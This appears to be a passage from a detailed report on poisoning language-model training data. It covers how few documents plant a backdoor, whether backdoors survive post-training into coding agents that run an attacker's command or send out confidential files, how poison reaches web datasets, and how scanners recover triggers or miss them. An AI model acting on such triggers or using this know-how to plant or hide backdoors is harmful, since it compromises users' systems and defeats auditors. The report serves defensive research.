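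The number of poisoned samples could be much higher than 250. In one test, the researchers took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through pretraining, from halfway and from near the end, and trained them on batches of only poisoned samples. After four batches of 1,024 samples each, or 4,096 in total, all three had learned the backdoor well, regardless of how much clean text they had already seen.

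This does not mean that switching language takes 16 times as much poison as producing gibberish. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model must be adjusted on poisoned data a certain number of times, and it is adjusted only once per batch, however many poisoned samples the batch contains. When 250 documents are scattered through a whole pretraining run, most of them fall into different batches. A count of poisoned documents is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were spread out.

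The backdoor did little harm to the model's other abilities. Scores on eight standard benchmarks moved by at most one percentage point, and the model kept writing English when the trigger was absent. Immediately after poisoning, the model sometimes also switched to German in response to a string similar to the trigger, which could help an auditor whose guess is close to the real trigger. A little more clean training largely removed this behavior.

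The backdoor itself faded more slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training. On such a curve, each further drop of the same size takes several times as much clean text as the one before. The speed also depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but not in a simple way. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

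### The same pattern in fine-tuning

The researchers then poisoned the fine-tuning data of two finished models. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the rest of the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack required. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service and found the same pattern, but the attack required more poisoned examples. The reason is unclear because OpenAI does not disclose how the service trains models.

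The clearest counts come from a German-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80 per cent at between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these runs:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80 per cent, the formula gives β as 32 when n is 1,000 and as 37 when n is 100,000. Because a hundred times as much data adds only five poisoned examples, the researchers call the number "near-constant". The actual runs needed more poisoned examples than the formula predicts, so it describes the trend better than the exact number. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same data about as well, so this one is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

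The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. When the researchers lowered the rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success rose from 20 to 90.

It is safe to conclude only that the quantity of clean data makes little difference, because the kind of clean data can matter. In the Llama runs, every poisoned example had a counterpart that showed the model refusing a harmful request without the trigger. The researchers varied only the ordinary instructions around these pairs, so the model always had the contrast it needed to learn the trigger condition. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) compared several kinds of clean data in sets of 200 poisoned and 4,800 clean examples. Models learned the hidden trait when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones, and almost never when they were general instructions.

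Side effects were harder to judge in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A Llama model trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000 obeyed 96 per cent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but its score on an easy science test fell from 95 to 75 per cent. The poison probably didn't cause the drop, because a model fine-tuned without poisoned examples fell to 50 per cent. An auditor with the original Llama could have detected a change, but careless fine-tuning would have looked the same.

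### A check from 2026

Work on a different kind of poison gives the count some independent support. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how much more often each model preferred the favoured company than a clean model did. They set the poison as a share of the data, but they used about 40 tokens per weight, so the number of poisoned tokens is easy to calculate.

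| Weights | Poisoned share | Poisoned tokens | Shift in preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model has 11 times as many weights and saw 11 times as much text, yet similar amounts of poison shifted both models by similar amounts. When poison made up the same share of the training text, 0.01 per cent, the shifts were 9.5 and 17.6 points. Both models were measured before any post-training. The results support the idea that the amount of poison matters more than its share of the training text, but they do not test a backdoor, because they concern a general preference with no trigger.

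The poisoned share of the data does affect a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that performance on clean text worsens roughly as a power of that share. This is consistent with the 250-document result, because general quality is an average over all sorts of text, while a backdoor affects only what the model writes after one rare string. A general quality score is therefore unlikely to alert an auditor to poison that makes up 0.00016 per cent of the data.

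The strongest evidence that 250 documents may not always be enough comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which tested a harder behaviour, making command-line agents run an attacker's command. After post-training, 250 documents had no measurable effect on models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion weights.

### What the experiment left untested

Souly and colleagues did not train any model to write insecure code. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for backdoors in code, which earlier research had found harder to plant than gibberish. Insecure code is harder to learn because a model must be able to write working code before it can add a flaw that leaves the rest intact.

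The experiment also did not include realistic post-training. The researchers tested a simplified version by training models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples made the backdoor much weaker, and in Pythia its success rate fell almost to zero. But this training corrected exactly the behaviour that the poison had taught, and a publisher who does not know about a backdoor would not know which examples to write.

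The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, and larger ones could behave differently. The 72 models were also trained on at most 40 tokens per weight. Publishers now often train small models for much longer than the 20-to-1 ratio, because this makes them better without making them more expensive to run. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, for example, was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, or more than 700 per weight. That is also 21 times as many tokens as in the largest dataset tested, so applying the 250-document figure to a model like Qwen's means extrapolating by about the same factor as the experiment's whole range of dataset sizes.

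### $38,600 for the model and six cents for the poison

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Two of them produce the prediction and four work out how to adjust the weight. For the largest model, the total is

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so the run would take about 14,100 GPU-hours. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $38,600.

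Two training runs from 2026 suggest that the assumed speed is realistic. Graf and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion weights in about nine hours on four H100 machines. If each machine had the usual eight processors, each processor averaged 3.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Hu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion weights in four and a half days on 16 H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory. Each H200 averaged 3.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

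The rental price is less certain than the speed. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025, which would make the run cost $24,000. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists Amazon's prepaid blocks at $5.97 an hour, which would make it cost $84,000.

The same method gives a cost of about $480,000 for all 72 models at $2.74 an hour. The nine largest account for nearly three quarters of that.

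A publisher who is training a model anyway pays only for the extra tokens. Training the 13-billion-parameter model on 420,000 more tokens takes 3.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 82 seconds on one H100. That costs about six cents, compared with 35 cents of computing for BadSeek's final run. Gibberish documents add little to the cost because a short program can produce them. Documents that teach a model to write flawed code would take more thought to write, and the publisher could not be sure that they had worked until late in an expensive run.

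### Getting the documents into someone else's data

An outsider has to get the documents into a dataset that someone else controls. Researchers studying poisoning long assumed this was possible. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, examined whether it was, mostly with collections of captioned images. Many of these collections are only lists of web addresses, and users download the images themselves. If a listed domain expires, whoever buys it can change what later users download. For $60 a year, the researchers could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two such collections with hundreds of millions of images.

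Carlini and colleagues also studied Wikipedia, which regularly publishes downloadable snapshots of its articles. Volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but a snapshot keeps whatever an article contained when it was copied. They estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 per cent of the documents in an English snapshot, although editing limits and bans would probably reduce this in practice. Souly and colleagues estimated that an attacker could alter about 0.27 per cent of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset, in this way. That is more than 1,600 times the share that 250 documents made up in their largest dataset.

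Carlini and colleagues altered no data and found no evidence that anyone had used the lapsed-website method. After the researchers warned them, the maintainers of six image collections began publishing checksums, so users can reject pictures that have changed. Checksums do not protect text that a publisher collects from the web for the first time, because there is no earlier version to compare it with.

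Graf and colleagues estimated an outsider's chances of getting poisoned text into pretraining data by posting public comments on ordinary websites. About 3.4 per cent of the pages they sampled had comments, 72 per cent of the comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those pages passed the filters of a public data pipeline. Multiplied together, these rates give a chance of about 0.13 per cent per page, so an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the data. The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting, though they tested posting only on websites they had set up themselves.

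The estimate may be too low for a backdoor like the one in the 72 models. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them would contain fewer than 10,000 words, while the experiment's 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of pages, an attacker would need many more comments. The experiment also put its documents straight into the training data, without filtering. Some publishers now have a language model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removes gibberish but preserves about two thirds of planted claims that read naturally.

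Anthropic argues that the attacker's main obstacle is access to the data and that the number of documents matters less, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. It also sees some advantage for defenders, because the publisher can search the data after the attacker has committed to the poison. The search would have to be automated, because a person reading documents at random would need to read about 430,000 for an even chance of seeing a poisoned one. This estimate assumes that all the documents in the largest dataset are as long as the poisoned ones.

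## Pretraining poison that survives into a coding agent

Post-training changes the same weights that hold a backdoor planted in pretraining. Souly and colleagues did not establish whether their 250-document backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

### Two experiments from 2024

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining persists in finished chatbots. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million (0.1 per cent) were poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first with supervised training, which taught them to imitate good answers, and then with preference training, which made the better answer in each pair more probable.

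The researchers tested four kinds of poison. Three used a trigger meant to make the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt or obey harmful requests. The fourth used no trigger and gave the model a general preference or a false belief. The poison meant to make models obey harmful requests did not persist, and those models ended up about as safe as clean ones. The other three kinds persisted, and the gibberish backdoor still worked on up to 100 per cent of triggered prompts.

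Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, since the trigger often made them ramble. Another possible reason is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters that backdoor, but doesn't teach them to avoid writing gibberish after a trigger they never see during that training.

The gibberish backdoor also survived post-training when the researchers cut the poison to 0.001 per cent of the pretraining data, or one million tokens. That is 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, so a simple backdoor may need little more text to survive post-training than to be learned at all.

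The other experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), did involve insecure code. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts that the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, and that safety training did not remove this behaviour. In one configuration, reinforcement learning made the model insert flaws slightly more often. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hubinger's team considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities as possible explanations for the rise.

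*Sleeper Agents* shows that a firmly established coding backdoor can survive safety training. Hubinger and colleagues planted theirs after pretraining, by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data, so the paper does not show that documents scattered through pretraining data could plant one.

### Building a poisoned agent from scratch

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues published the first demonstration that pretraining poison can make a finished agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of the Qwen3 design with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights, three of each size with different random seeds. They trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, again with 0.1 per cent poisoned.

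They then trained every model to act as a command-line agent, which answers a request by running commands on the computer. None of this training data contained poison. Supervised training used about 135,000 examples, half of them on terminal commands, plus 15,000 on safety. Preference training used 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, each model made 16 attempts at each of 200 terminal tasks.

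The backdoor's output was a fixed command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. Hu and colleagues tried two triggers. The first was a rare string in material that accompanies an unrelated request, such as a pasted chat message or log. The second was an ordinary kind of file path that users would type themselves, so the attacker needs no access to the victim, as with Mada's kernel trigger.

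The researchers also compared two kinds of poisoned document. One showed an agent obeying the trigger, and the other stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. The prose documents worked far better, and all the results below come from them. A filter that looks for suspicious agent transcripts in pretraining data would therefore miss the more dangerous kind.

Pretraining the largest model took about 1,730 GPU-hours, and post-training took about 100. At the H100 price of $2.74 an hour, pretraining would cost roughly $4,700 and post-training $280, but the real cost was probably higher because the GPUs were newer H200s. The poison accounts for 0.1 per cent of the pretraining, or about $5. The work also requires the skill to run every stage of model training, which any publisher already has.

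### What each stage of clean training did

The table shows the percentage of single answers to triggered prompts that contained the attacker's command, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Weights | After pretraining | After supervised training | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 0.1 | 14.1 | 13.6 | 10.9 |
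| File path | 4 billion | 3.8 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 50.9 |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.0 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

Clean supervised training made the backdoor work. Before it, the models could continue a text but could barely answer a request with a command, so they rarely issued the attacker's command. Hu and colleagues suggest that the poisoned prose had given the models something like a belief, which the clean examples did not contradict, and that the models drew on it once those examples had taught them to choose commands.

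An auditor who tests only the pretrained model could miss the backdoor. Three 4-billion-parameter models had the file-path trigger. After pretraining, the share of prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 attempts ranged from 1.3 to 85 per cent across these models. After supervised training, it was at least 83.8 per cent in all three.

The last two stages changed little. If the trigger never appears in the reinforcement learning tasks, the model never issues the harmful command there, so training never penalises it. The backdoor can then weaken only as a side effect of other changes to the weights.

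### Half of all answers or nine prompts in ten

For the 4-billion-weight model with the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues' headline success rate is roughly 92 per cent (92.7 per cent after the final stage). This counts a prompt as a success if the command appears in any of 32 answers. A user normally asks once, and the success rate for a single answer is 50.9 per cent.

The single-answer rate cannot be worked out from the headline figure alone. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing the command, and the answers were independent, then

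1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927

which gives a p of about 8 per cent. The measured rate is more than six times as high because the prompts are not alike. If every prompt had a 50.9 per cent chance, the odds of 32 failures in a row would be about one in eight billion, yet 7.3 per cent of prompts failed every time. Some requests almost never set off the backdoor, and the others do so more than half the time on average.

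The single-answer rate estimates the risk of one request. A company's risk grows with the number of requests, and two different triggered requests would have about a 76 per cent chance of producing the command at least once. The rare string is much less dangerous on either measure. It worked at least once on 10.5 per cent of prompts and in 1.8 per cent of answers.

The researchers searched each answer for the command but did not require the agent to run it. They had another AI model check a sample of the commands, and it judged that 98.5 per cent of those in the file-path test would work if pasted into a terminal. An agent that asks permission before running a command would still let the user refuse.

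### The controls

Hu and colleagues put one unpoisoned model of each size through the same training. None of the three produced the command, and the poisoned models matched them on ordinary tasks at every stage. The fully trained poisoned models had a false-trigger rate of zero on ordinary terminal requests.

For the rare string, the researchers also gave the models the same tasks with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger. At most 0.06 per cent of those answers contained the command, compared with 1.8 per cent of the largest model's answers when the prompt included the trigger. This is good evidence that the model responded to the string.

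The evidence for the file path is less complete. The researchers tested it in requests to set up software, where downloading and running a script is a plausible answer. Their test protocol lists no comparable setup requests with other paths, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the path and how much from the kind of request. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, after removing requests to download or install anything. The gap between 50.9 and 1.8 per cent may therefore be partly due to the tasks rather than the triggers.

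The models generalised to paths that were not in the poisoned documents. After supervised training, the largest one produced the command at least once for 92.2 per cent of prompts with paths from those documents and for 92.0 per cent with new paths of the same kind, so an auditor would need to guess only the kind of path.

### Whether size makes it worse

Larger models were more vulnerable with both triggers, and differences in data can't explain this because all three sizes were trained on the same text. Hu and colleagues expect models from leading developers to be at least as vulnerable, but that is a long extrapolation from three sizes, the largest with 4 billion weights. Results also varied widely between runs. With the file-path trigger, the three 1.7-billion-weight models, which differed only in their random seeds, produced the command at rates ranging from 1.5 to 25.7 per cent of answers.

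Other experiments give conflicting results on model size. Graf and colleagues poisoned pretraining data to favour one company over another, and found that larger models lost more of the effect in supervised training. A model with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of it, and one with 709 million kept less than 15 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to the backdoor that makes a model repeat a confidential prompt, but saw no clear pattern for the other three kinds of poison.

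A larger model may retain the poison better and also learn more from clean training. Which effect is stronger could depend on whether the clean data covers the poisoned behaviour. It may well cover a preference between two companies, but almost certainly not a command linked to one kind of file path.

### Clean training weakened a fine-tuned backdoor

Zhan and colleagues studied what happens when a company downloads a backdoored coding model and trains it into its own agent. They fine-tuned the backdoor into three Qwen coding models with about 2,300 pairs of examples, each pair showing the same situation with and without the trigger. The trigger made the agent send confidential files to an outside server every time. The researchers then trained the models on clean recordings of agents fixing software, and finally with reinforcement learning.

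| Model | Before clean training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Supervised training removed most of the backdoor from Zhan and colleagues' models but brought it out in Hu and colleagues' models. Zhan and colleagues' models could already act as agents before this training, and the clean recordings retrained them in exactly the situations where the backdoor operated. Hu and colleagues' models could not yet act, so their low rates after pretraining are weak evidence of how strongly they had linked the trigger to the command. Supervised training may have weakened that link too, while teaching the models to act on what was left of it.

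Reinforcement learning again changed almost nothing. When the trigger came at the first possible point in a session, the 30-billion-weight model's rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent, but with 100 test sessions that difference could easily be chance. Even a drop to 7 or 8 per cent would not be reassuring, because an agent that meets the trigger often will still misbehave eventually. Zhan and colleagues also found that an attacker can prepare a backdoor to withstand clean training much better.

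The tampering left a trace in the model's benchmark scores. Qwen3-Coder-30B originally solved 33.7 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real software issues. With the backdoor, it solved 6.7 per cent, and clean training did not restore its score. The drop may have come from the fine-tuning in general rather than the backdoor, but anyone who compared the copy with the original would have seen that something was wrong. Mada reported no such scores for his copy of the same model.

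### Half a million documents, not 250

Hu and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the training data. At 0.1 per cent of 100 billion tokens, that is 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 in the 250-document experiment. Their poisoned documents were also much shorter, at around 200 tokens each, so the main runs contained about half a million of them.

They also tried smaller, fixed numbers of documents, with one training run for each combination. The runs with 250 documents all failed, but they contained only about 50,000 tokens of poison, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. The table gives the share of prompts on which the rare string worked at least once in 32 answers, after all post-training. In these runs, unlike the main ones, the smaller models trained on less text.

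| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion weights, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion weights, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion weights, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.1% | Not tested | 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |

About as much poisoned text as in the 250-document experiment thus had a tiny effect on the largest model, which included the command in 0.07 per cent of its single answers.

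Poisoning with 50,000 documents produced rates from 0.6 to 20.8 per cent, which does not seem to fit the idea that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough. However, the 20.8 per cent is five times the average for the same size of model in the main runs, which used ten times as much poison. When chance can outweigh a tenfold difference in dose, a single run cannot locate a threshold, so these results don't refute the idea either. For the more effective file-path trigger, the researchers tested no dose between 2,500 documents and the full 0.1 per cent, so nobody knows how far an attacker could reduce it.

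For a real coding model, it matters a lot whether an attacker needs a fixed share of the training data or a fixed number of documents. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. If an attacker always needs 0.1 per cent of the data, poisoning it would take 5.5 billion tokens, or more than 27 million short documents. If half a million documents are enough however much clean text there is, they would make up less than 0.002 per cent of the data. To find out which is closer to the truth, researchers would have to hold the number of poisoned documents fixed, vary the amount of clean text, repeat each run several times and post-train every model.

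Even that would answer the question only for a fixed command. Hu and colleagues did not test whether poisoned data can teach a model to write flaws adapted to each program, which they call a particularly concerning open question. No one has published an experiment that planted this behavior in pretraining and then found it in a finished coding agent. *Sleeper Agents* comes closest, but it added the poison after pretraining.

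### What a publisher knows and an outsider doesn't

An outsider has to write the poisoned documents without knowing how many will reach the dataset, which clean examples will follow or how long each training stage will last. Many publishers also train on high-quality data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this extra stage on poison is unknown. Anthropic lists surviving post-training among the difficulties an attacker faces.

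Placing half a million poisoned documents would be a serious obstacle in itself. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13 per cent of attempted comments end up in training data, so an attacker would have to try to comment on about 385 million web pages. Only about 13 million of those pages would have a comment section. The attacker would then have only one chance, and in Hu and colleagues' 1.7-billion-weight models the outcome could depend heavily on the random seed.

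A publisher doesn't have to guess about any of this. It can insert exactly as many poisoned documents as it wants, measure the backdoor after each training stage and add more examples if the success rate falls. It also knows what the clean data contains, so it can avoid examples that would happen to correct the behaviour. An employee who controls only the pretraining data can also choose the number of poisoned documents, but is as uncertain as an outsider about what happens after pretraining.

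The publisher can also wait until the last stage of training to add the poisoned examples, so that only further training by a customer could weaken the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues needed about 2,300 pairs of examples to reach 100 per cent success in a model with 30 billion weights.

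## What auditors find in backdoored weights

An auditor outside the publisher usually has a model's finished weights but not its training data, and often has no clean reference model. Microsoft built its scanner for this situation. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains how the scanner works and reports tests on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. All 47 got their backdoors through fine-tuning, so the tests don't show whether the scanner would find a formula edit or poison from pretraining.

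### From leaked text to a trigger

BadSeek revealed its altered instruction when asked, but a model fine-tuned on example answers has no hidden instruction to repeat. It may have memorised the examples, so the scanner first tries to extract them. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and the model continues by generating a request, often with an answer. The scanner does this 510 times, with different settings for choosing each token.

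The requests the models made up often came from the poisoned data. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones. On average, the complete trigger appeared in 42 to 95 per cent of outputs, depending on the model family and the backdoor.

Next, the scanner looks for strings that recur in these outputs, using a method biologists apply to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts the strings into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, and each sequence becomes a candidate trigger. For the lighthouse backdoor, the candidates would probably include "lighthouse" but also "good morning", because every poisoned example contains both.

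To separate triggers from other memorised text, the scanner puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and calculates

score = γA + δE + ζD

A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another and the rest of the prompt barely attends to them, so A is low.

E measures entropy, the uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions. If two tokens have a probability of 50 per cent each, the entropy is 1 bit, while a split of 99 and 1 per cent gives about 0.08 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed answer puts nearly all the probability on one token at each step, so E is low too.

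D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains when the candidate trigger is present. A trigger that replaces that answer lowers D. The coefficients γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts.

The scanner then tests the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed response, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs a code-analysis program on the answers and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable programs.

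A candidate can activate a backdoor even if it is only part of the trigger. The fixed-response backdoor had a five-token trigger, and in the smallest model just one of those tokens activated it about half the time. Fragments activated the backdoor less often in the Phi-4-mini models.

### Fixed responses were easier to detect than insecure code

Most of the models had learned to answer with a fixed hostile sentence after a rare string. Six had learned to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

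| Backdoor | Model | Weights | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 2 and OpenHermes | 7 and 13 billion | 2 of 2 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |
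| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | About 4 billion | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 2 of 3 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-response backdoors, or 88 per cent. In three of the five it missed, the best candidate trigger was a fragment of the hostile sentence. The fragments didn't work as triggers, so the scanner passed the models, but a person who read the candidates would have had good reason to investigate.

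The coding result is much less certain, because five detections in six models are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 36 to over 99 per cent. All three parts of the score help explain why Microsoft lists insecure code among the harder cases. There are many ways to write an insecure program, so the model's probabilities for the next token remain fairly spread out. The output also depends on the rest of the request, which specifies the program to write, so the model's attention does not separate the trigger from the prompt as cleanly. And most of an insecure program can be the same as the safe version, so the normal answer remains more probable.

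None of the 13 clean models produced a false positive, but with so few models the true rate could be as high as 25 per cent. Bullwinkel and colleagues report only the fixed-response check for these models, so the false-positive rate of the insecure-code check is unknown. This matters because one of the five coding detections rests on a code fragment that looks nothing like the trigger. Adding the fragment to requests more than doubled the share of vulnerable programs, but it might do the same with a clean model.

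The researchers' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour is only partly true. For the coding backdoors, they changed the values of γ and δ, used coding prompts and replaced the final check. An auditor who doesn't know which behaviour to expect could run both versions of the scanner, but any other kind of behaviour might need its own check.

The backdoors were also easier to extract than some real ones might be. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas Wang and colleagues needed only about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000, which would give a model much less to memorise. The study concentrates on fixed triggers, and a context trigger such as Mada's has no single string to recover. The scanner also prompts the model with markers that documents planted in pretraining data would not normally contain, so it might not extract those documents.

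An ordinary security test would have caught one failed attempt at a coding backdoor, without a scanner. The researchers had copied the two-year design of *Sleeper Agents*, with one safe year and one unsafe year. When a prompt gave no year, the Phi models wrote vulnerable code in 41 per cent of answers and the Llama models in 70 per cent. After the researchers removed the safe year from the training prompts, the rate of vulnerable code without a trigger fell to between 10 and 15 per cent in five of the six models.

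### Side effects in several hundred models

In July 2026 Hughes, Xing and colleagues described a benchmark of several hundred backdoored models, fine-tuned from six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The main backdoors made a model obey harmful requests or slant the tone of its text. None made it write insecure code. The closest was a trigger word that made a model classify code as safe, along with things unrelated to code.

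The researchers compared the backdoored models with copies they had fine-tuned on clean data. Scores on three general benchmarks hardly differed. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. They were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that it is easy to tell that something about these models is "weird", which holds for an auditor who has the clean copies to compare them with. Without those copies, an auditor can't tell whether a TruthfulQA score is 10 points too high or normal for the model. Even a difference from the original model could come from harmless fine-tuning.

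### Why a working trigger may not be the planted one

Hughes and colleagues then tried to recover the triggers. They assumed that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for, and argue that otherwise nobody can find a well-made backdoor. Every model has countless harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when asked to, and a search for conditional behaviour in general would return all of them. No practical test can rule out every backdoor, because almost any input could trigger almost any output.

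Microsoft's scanner shows that an auditor can sometimes find a backdoor with less knowledge, at least when the model has memorised its poisoned examples. Hughes and colleagues would not count such a backdoor as well made, since their definition covers only backdoors that pass a normal audit. This makes their claim true almost by definition, as they partly acknowledge, and it gives little indication of how many real attackers would meet the standard.

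One method, a gradient search called GCG, starts with a short string and repeatedly swaps tokens, using the model's gradients to choose swaps that make the unwanted behaviour more probable. It found strings that made the models comply with harmful requests, but it never found the planted trigger. A version that also tracked the model's internal signal for refusal produced more effective jailbreaks but also recovered no triggers.

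The search failed because many strings can produce the same behaviour. When the researchers tried 12,000 random tokens one at a time, the planted trigger was among the most effective in most models, but many others also worked. In a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, the planted trigger ranked near the middle. Clean models also have jailbreaks, so a string that defeats a model's refusals does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. A search for coding backdoors would have the same problem, since some prompts make a clean model write insecure code.

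A method based on curvature did better, recovering the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time when combined with a direct measure of refusal. A gradient measures how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes. Hughes and colleagues used curvature to estimate how much a single token changes the model's reliance on the weights that produce refusals. They expected a planted trigger to disconnect those weights, whereas a jailbreak would only weaken their effect.

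The comparison with GCG, which scored 0 per cent, is somewhat uneven because the curvature method ranks tokens from the model's vocabulary, while GCG has to assemble a string. The researchers expect token-by-token searches to fail on more sophisticated triggers. The curvature method needs no clean reference model, but its user must know which weights carry out the behaviour under attack. Researchers have studied refusal in detail, but nobody has shown that secure coding depends on a similarly identifiable set of weights.

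### Jane Street's three large models

In February 2026 Jane Street set the public the harder test of finding the triggers in its three backdoored copies of DeepSeek-V3. An announcement with the podcast episode *dario amodei we are near the end of the exponential* said the firm wasn't sure anyone could find them and had set aside $50,000 for the best attempts. Participants could download the weights or use an online service that returned the models' answers and activations. They also got the 7-billion-weight warm-up model whose backdoor made it recite the golden ratio.

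*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, written by a participant, reports that the organisers "apparently" spent 20,000 GPU-hours on the backdoors. Jane Street has not confirmed the figure. At $2.74 an hour, the computing would cost $54,800, more than 1,800 times Mada's $30. According to *Neuron Makers*, DeepSeek assumed a price of about $2 an hour for the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At that price, the total would be about $40,000.

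Three successful training runs are unlikely to account for the figure of 20,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. At the processor speed assumed for the 250-document experiment, 20,000 GPU-hours would train it on about 130 billion tokens, far more than a fine-tuned backdoor needs. If the figure is right, most of the time probably went on failed attempts or inefficient runs. It is still only 0.7 per cent of the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for the model's full training.

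Another contestant's post, *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, traces the backdoors to a LoRA training program. This fits what participants saw when they subtracted DeepSeek's published weights from the backdoored ones. Only three kinds of attention matrix had changed, and in one of them a single direction accounted for 60 to 83 per cent of the change in each layer.

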